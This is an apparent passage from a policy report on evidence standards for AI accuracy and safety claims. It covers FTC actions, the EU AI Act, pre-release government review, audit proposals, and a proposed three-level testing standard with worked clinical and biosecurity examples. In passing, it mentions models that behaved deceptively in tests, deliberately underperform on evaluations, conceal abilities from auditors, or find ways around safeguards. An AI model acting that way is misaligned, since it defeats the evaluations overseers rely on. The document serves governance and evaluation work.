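The public had until 31 July to comment. Sayyed supported the exclusion for hallucinations and agreed that AI products should not be exempt from the law on deception. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say in public. Other commenters wanted the FTC to drop the plan. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked it to withdraw the statement "in its entirety", and EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argued that only Congress can override state AI laws and had repeatedly declined to do so.

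The objections most relevant to accuracy are about measurement. ACT, a trade association for app developers, wrote that "best output" is not a uniform standard, because what users can reasonably expect depends on a product's purpose and audience. Diagnostic regulators would recognise this as a point about intended use. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasted slogans such as "truth-seeking AI companion" with the specific, measurable claims in the FTC's earlier cases. It also asked how the agency would distinguish a hallucination from deliberate steering.

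Cato is right that nobody can test a slogan in a randomised trial, but its second question has at least a partial answer. An evaluator could write pairs of factual questions that differ only in which political side the correct answer favours. A general lack of knowledge should cause about as many errors on one side as on the other, while steering would cause more on one. But a slant in the training data could have the same effect as steering, so the FTC would still need internal documents to show that the company designed the system that way.

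Safety restrictions are another difficult case. Cato notes that Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with filters that send some questions to less capable models, and argues that the proposal would make this look deceptive. Sayyed reports that a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity, which would cover some of these filters, but he considers the exemption inconsistent with the rest of the theory. Whether or not the filters are legally deceptive, an accuracy figure measured on the main model does not apply to questions sent to a weaker one.

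Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the end of the comment period as the last step in its timeline. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, since a policy statement only announces how the agency intends to apply existing law. It would also have little practical effect on hallucination rates, because it leaves them to the evidence rule.

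### The FTC's investigations in 2026

The agency's investigations may matter more for safety claims. In the summer of 2026 the FTC began examining AI developers for possible violations of consumer protection law, and on 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

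Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC has not accused either company of deception, and it has said little about its aims. But with both the marketing and the incident records, its lawyers could compare what a company told the public about safety with what its staff knew at the time. That would be a new test for system cards, because if a company wrote that a model had passed its safety evaluations, the FTC could ask whether the company had a reasonable basis for believing those evaluations would detect a problem.

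States can ask similar questions. On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, specifically covers the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It is the closest US counterpart to a rule on safety evaluation results, although developers still choose the tests.

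### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to declare each system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions that come with the product. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing people's credit and marking exams. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

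This is much like a diagnostic label, but with two important gaps. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and so far it lets the provider choose the metric. A provider could therefore declare only overall accuracy, which can be high even for a system that never flags anyone. A regulator might well object, but the Act does not explicitly require providers to report sensitivity and specificity together, which the FDA recommends for diagnostic tests.

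Most providers check their own compliance. AI systems built into products that already require an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, need one too, and some biometric systems may need one. Other providers prepare technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, and show it to the authorities on request.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will largely determine which accuracy figures are acceptable. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 deadline and then adopted emergency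 measures intended to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A similar delay followed the EU's regulation on diagnostic tests, but its cause was a shortage of reviewers.

Many of the claims in dispute in the US would fall outside the high-risk rules. For example, a legal research tool counts as high-risk when a court uses it to interpret the law, but generally not when a law firm does. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about holidays or history is not high-risk, so its developer does not have to declare a hallucination rate.

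Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers must document how they tested a model and what they found, and give this to the EU's AI Office if asked, although some open-source models are exempt. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

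A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time it is released. They commit to run scientifically rigorous and reproducible evaluations, to make enough effort to draw out what a model can do, and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. The code also covers models that deliberately underperform. But it sets no minimum for how often an evaluation must detect a dangerous ability, so a provider can comply and still rely on an insensitive test.

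The results also go mainly to the regulator. The AI Office may learn how a model performed on each evaluation, while a hospital or bank that wants to use the model sees what the developer chooses to publish. If it builds its own system on the model, it also gets some documentation on the model's capabilities and limits. A diagnostic manufacturer, by contrast, must make its performance figures available to the laboratories that buy the test.

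### Government access before release in the United States

The US has recently come closer to reviewing the most capable models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. According to the Cato Institute, the government's reason was concern about security and safety. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

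Outsiders know very little about the evidence the government examines. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so they cannot tell which abilities the government tests for, what result would delay a release, or how often its tests would detect a dangerous ability. Thirty days is longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but the length of a review is weak evidence of its sensitivity.

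The government has been more open before. In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published reports on their methods, results and limitations. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a weapons or hacking test could help an attacker, or help a developer train a model to pass. The government could still publish the general subjects of its tests, the number of tasks, who ran the tests and how they performed on models already known to have the ability being tested. The FDA's public summary of IDx-DR contains comparable information about a commercial product.

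The table compares the main rules in the two fields as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must show | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Manufacturers of most moderate- and high-risk tests | That the test is safe and effective, or at least as good as one already on sale | Before sale | The FDA, with performance figures on the label for users |
| EU diagnostics regulation | Manufacturers of diagnostic tests | Scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance | Before sale, with extended deadlines for older tests | A notified body, for most tests |
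| FTC evidence rule | Any company that makes a factual claim about an AI product | A reasonable basis for the claim | The company must have it when it makes the claim | The FTC, if it investigates |
| Texas agreement with Pieces | Pieces Technologies | The definition of each advertised metric and how the company calculated it | Whenever it advertises the metric, until 2029 | Customers, with monitoring by the state |
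| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk | On releasing a new model | The public |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Accuracy levels and metrics | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Organisations that use the system, and authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Evaluations, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | Since August 2025 for new models | The EU's AI Office |
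| US access framework | Developers of top models, officially as volunteers | Access to the model; the criteria are not public | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government |

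## An evidence standard for decisions to deploy AI

No published rule on AI specifies how many cases a developer has to test or how low an error rate has to be. Several proposals would go further and require testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, before release. The main disagreements are about who should do the testing and whether a bad result could stop the release.

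### Approval on the FDA's model

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, recommended something like it for large-scale AI deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI and points to the success of the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, suggest licences for deploying frontier models widely and perhaps for developing them, because licences can prevent harm and are already common in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

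A regulator's power to refuse approval also improves the evidence. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more. A firm that expects to bring more products to the same regulator also has reason to behave well.

Even so, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's system would suit frontier AI without major changes. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but an AI model can become more dangerous if a customer retrains it or connects it to new tools. Regulators also know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, while nobody has a full list of the harms to test for in AI. And an unreleased model could be stolen and used, whereas an abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems. They also warn that approval does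 not guarantee follow-up studies. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 they had committed to.

Other critics reject licensing altogether. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts licensing with the Trump administration's "try-first" policy, which treats AI as an opportunity. Carpenter and Ezell report that libertarian writers would rely on self-regulation and on the right of injured people to sue. Lawsuits can deter a company when victims know what harmed them, but a patient who receives the wrong drug because of a faulty AI summary may never learn that the summary was the cause.

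In AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), an expert group called the comparison with the FDA "a blunt metaphor" but still thought AI policy could learn from how the agency makes companies produce information. Requiring such information does not depend on licensing, since a hospital can also demand a trial before it buys a product.

### Audits with stated levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit in which private auditors examine AI companies using confidential information. It argues that companies cannot publish everything an outsider would need, and that nobody should have to trust a company to check its own work.

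| Assurance | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of the model and some documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| Moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
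| High | Several years, with full access to models and staff | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier AI and, soon, moderate assurance for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

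A buyer can see from this scale how far an auditor had to rely on the company's word. But the levels grade access and effort and do not include a measured detection rate. One sample conclusion for a limited audit is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader would still need to know how often the same auditors find that ability in models that have it.

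### What developers proposed in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law, arguing that no single company should decide the pace of AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the blueprint line by line. The law would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models before release, and large developers to have an independent audit every year. But the Center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Khan also objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk" and relies on methods for measuring loss of control that do not exist yet.

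Anthropic (2026) published a competing framework eight days later. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each developer's assessment of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. To stop developers from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

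Anthropic also wants a way to block dangerous models and lists several options. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company supported transparency laws while the risks were unclear because early rules might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for governments to regulate AI models as they regulate aircraft.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could also stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. Amodei argues against self-regulation on the grounds that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

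A confidential Anthropic draft suggests blocking a model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Besides the size of the harm, a regulator would have to decide how likely it must be, and how much testing would show that the risk is lower than that.

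### A standard in three levels

The standard below is the author's own proposal. It applies to a particular use of an AI system, and the evidence it requires depends on the worst harm an unnoticed error could plausibly cause.

- **Level one** is for errors that are cheap to put right, such as a clumsy sentence in a draft advertisement.
- **Level two** is for errors that can cost someone money, a job or a court case. Legal research tools belong here.
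- **Level three** is for errors that can kill or seriously injure people. It covers many medical uses, and also safety evaluations for dangerous abilities.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One | A definition of the use and of what counts as an error | Two rates that count different errors cannot be compared |
| One | The denominator and all the counts, including abstentions | The same results can produce very different rates |
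| One | The number and source of the cases | A buyer needs them to calculate a confidence interval and judge whether the cases resemble its own |
| Two | A representative sample | A rate from unusually easy or hard cases does not apply to ordinary use |
| Two | A grader checked against people on this system's answers | A grader's mistakes can outnumber the errors it is counting |
| Two | An independent tester | The seller benefits from a flattering result |
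| Three | A performance goal fixed in advance | Otherwise the seller can choose a threshold that its product has already met |
| Three | A prospective trial in the setting of use | Local records, staff and software may cause errors that a laboratory test misses |
| Three | Outside review of the plan and the results | The buyer and the tester may both have overlooked a flaw |
| Three | Monitoring after deployment | The users, the cases and the system can all change |

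The organisation that deploys the system should choose the level, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use. The organisation will often have to decide which errors are serious, since most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed do not distinguish between minor and severe harms. It should choose a lower level on the grounds that an employee checks every answer only if it has measured how many errors the employee catches.

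### A hospital buys a record summariser

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that summarises each patient's record when they go home. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill someone, so this is a level three use. The hospital decides that fewer than 1% of summaries may contain an error that could change treatment. Its performance goal is for the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such errors to be below 1%.

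The hospital first runs the software on the records of consecutive patients without letting staff use the summaries. McKinney and colleagues call this silent prospective deployment and place it between tests on old records and randomised trials. The vendor agrees not to change the model during the trial. An independent team of doctors compares every summary with the full record, so the hospital does not need an AI grader. The doctors note the type of each error and how much harm it could do.

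If the doctors find two serious errors in 600 summaries, the observed rate is 0.33%, a third of what the hospital allows, but the upper limit is 1.2%, so the software fails. Two errors in 800 summaries would give an upper limit of 0.9%, and the software would pass.

The hospital must choose between 600 and 800 before the trial begins. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the software has about a 1.3% chance of passing a trial of 800. If the hospital tests 600 and adds another 200 only when the software fails, the chance rises to about 2.3%, and it would keep rising with every extra batch.

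A trial of 800 would also often fail good software, because it allows only two errors. Software with a true error rate of 0.33% would pass about half the time. A trial of 1,500 allows seven errors, and the same software would pass about 87% of the time. A vendor that trusts its product therefore has good reason to pay for the larger trial.

These calculations assume that the doctors notice every error. If one doctor reads each summary and notices 80% of the serious errors, the upper limit for two errors in 800 rises to 1.1%, and the software should fail. Two doctors who each notice 80%, and who miss errors independently, would together notice 96%. The limit would then be 0.94%, and the software would pass. The hospital can check these detection rates by planting errors in some extra summaries.

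The hospital should also measure how often its doctors' own summaries contain serious errors, and take that rate into account when it sets the goal rather than after the software has failed. If the doctors' rate is 2%, rejecting software with an upper limit of 1.2% would probably leave patients worse off.

Passing the trial shows that the summaries are accurate enough, but not that patients benefit. To find out, the hospital could give the software to randomly chosen groups of doctors and compare the results. McKinney and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose which outcome to compare, because deaths matter most but depend on many things besides the software, while an outcome that is easier to trace to the software may matter less to patients.

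Once the software is in use, doctors could read 50 random summaries a month. If the rate of serious errors rose to 3%, they would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one in the first month. Even at a rate of 0.25%, the chance would be 12%, so a single error should lead to a larger check rather than immediate withdrawal.

### When the vendor changes the model

Six months later, the vendor replaces the underlying language model, but the trial result applies to the old version. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

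The new model writes new summaries, so the doctors' verdicts on the old ones no longer apply, and even an AI grader would need to be checked again. The hospital therefore needs a new trial with the same goal, preferably on new patients whose records the vendor has not seen. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice of the change and keep the old version available until the trial is over.

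A trial could meet the goal with as few as 381 summaries, but only if none of them contained a serious error. Software with a true error rate of 0.25% would make at least one such error in 381 summaries about 61% of the time, so a good product would probably fail.

Small changes do not need all this. The hospital and the vendor can agree on a change control plan in advance. If an update alters only the layout, for example, software can confirm that the words are the same, and a doctor can check that nothing important has become hard to find.

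### A safety evaluation that finds nothing

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. If the claim is wrong, many people could die, so it also needs level three evidence. Here the safety evaluation is the test, so someone has to validate the whole evaluation as well as its grader.

| Requirement | Can the developer meet it today? |
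|---|---|
| A defined claim, with all counts and the source of the tasks | Yes |
| A representative sample | Partly, because nobody can list everything an attacker might try |
| A validated evaluation | Partly: experts can check the grading, but the detection rate is harder to measure |
| An independent tester | Yes |
| A performance goal fixed in advance | For the model's score, yes; for the evaluation's detection rate, a goal is easy to set but not yet possible to test |
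| A prospective trial in the setting of use | No, because nobody can ethically let real attackers try |
| Outside review | Partly, since the methods for the deepest audits are not ready |
| Monitoring | Yes, if the model runs on the developer's servers, but not if anyone can download it |

The detection rate is the most serious gap. To show that an evaluation detects the ability at least 90% of the time, the developer would have to run it on at least 36 models known to have the ability, and it would have to detect it in every one. The models would also have to differ enough to count as separate cases. No such collection exists for weapons. Planted-flaw audits can supply enough cases for other behaviours, but they may not show how well an evaluation detects this ability.

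The developer also needs the equivalent of scientific validity, which for Barnett and Thiergart means that a model that fails the test task must also fail at the dangerous one. As with elicitation, they think developers might be able to justify this claim for misuse by people, if their experts understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They don't think developers can justify it yet for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a route no human would think of.

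*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testing sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so safeguards have to cover more than evaluators observe, though nobody knows how much more. Under the standard proposed here, a developer that cannot meet all the level three requirements may publish its negative result but may not use it to justify weakening its safeguards.

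The developer would then need evidence that the safeguards work, which is easier to collect. Testers can set a target in advance, try many kinds of attack and count how many succeed. Safeguards are less convincing when the danger comes from the model itself, because it may find a way around them. Barnett and Thiergart propose that development stop whenever a developer cannot justify its assumptions. That is stricter than this standard, but delay is hard to argue against when a release cannot be reversed, as when anyone can download the model.

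### Cost and speed

The most obvious objection is cost, which depends on the level. Level one costs almost nothing, because a developer that has calculated a rate already has the counts. Level three is expensive. If two doctors spend ten minutes each on 800 summaries, the reading takes about 267 hours and costs about $40,000 at $150 an hour. This is probably worth it for a hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year, because an error rate of 1.2% would mean 600 serious errors annually, compared with about 167 at 0.33%.

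A clinic that sends home ten patients a day would need 80 days just to collect the summaries. Several clinics could share a trial and each run a small check. Cost is much less of a problem for frontier developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which Anthropic's framework could start to apply.

Speed is a more difficult problem, because developers may release new models every few weeks. The large hospital would collect 800 summaries in about six days, but its doctors could easily need another five weeks to read them. Over those six weeks the hospital would produce about 5,800 summaries. Suppose the current version makes serious errors in 0.33% of them. If the new version would halve that rate, waiting leads to about 10 extra errors. If the new version would raise it to 2%, waiting prevents about 96. With only these two possibilities, waiting is better if the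 chance of getting the 2% version is above about 9%.

A hospital can also skip versions, but the public cannot skip a frontier model that might help attackers. A review before release therefore needs enough time and staff. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a missed deadline leads to a full release. A safer rule would allow release only to a limited group of customers until the review is finished. Developers can evidently tolerate some delay. According to Stanton, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its competitors may be unwilling to do the same without a law.

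### The advantage to large firms

Khan describes OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for startups that are about to reach the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell also expect large companies to cope better with heavy reporting requirements. This standard would also be harder on startups, because one with two doctors on its staff will find a trial of 1,500 summaries much harder to arrange than a company with a clinical research department.

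Linking the requirements to harm helps small firms, because a firm with a harmless product only has to meet level one. Shared testing, like the US government's comparison of antibody tests in 2020, would help more. A public body could keep a secret set of medical records for testing summarisers and charge small firms little or nothing, though each hospital would still need a local trial.

Exempting small firms from level three would be a mistake, because patients are in no less danger when the vendor is small. Anthropic's framework exempts smaller developers on the grounds that dangerous models currently take a lot of computing power to train. The company acknowledges that this may change, and that a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense.

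Large firms would still have some advantage. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may even work best in an industry with only a few companies, since a regulator can keep track of them. A government that wants both strict review and many competitors will probably have to pay for some of the testing itself.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Sampling cannot rule out very rare catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without one to show that a model fails catastrophically in no more than one in ten million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations a year would still have about 100 catastrophic failures each year.

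More cases would not help with dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of bank stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the crash of 2008, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

This objection is sound against treating a level three pass as proof of safety, but less convincing as an argument against testing, because most errors that harm patients or customers are common enough to measure. For rare disasters, the developer has to rely more on limiting the damage when a prediction is wrong. It can release a model to a few customers first, restrict what the model can do without a person's approval, and keep the ability to withdraw it.

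Test results may hardly affect the decision to release a model. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks 1 in 100,000. A clean result from an evaluation that detects half of all dangerous models would only lower their estimates to about 1 in 200 and 1 in 200,000. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest response merely because someone can imagine a terrible outcome. But a regulator that approves the model is relying largely on an estimate that no test has confirmed, so Kaur's advice to publish the assumed odds matters most here.
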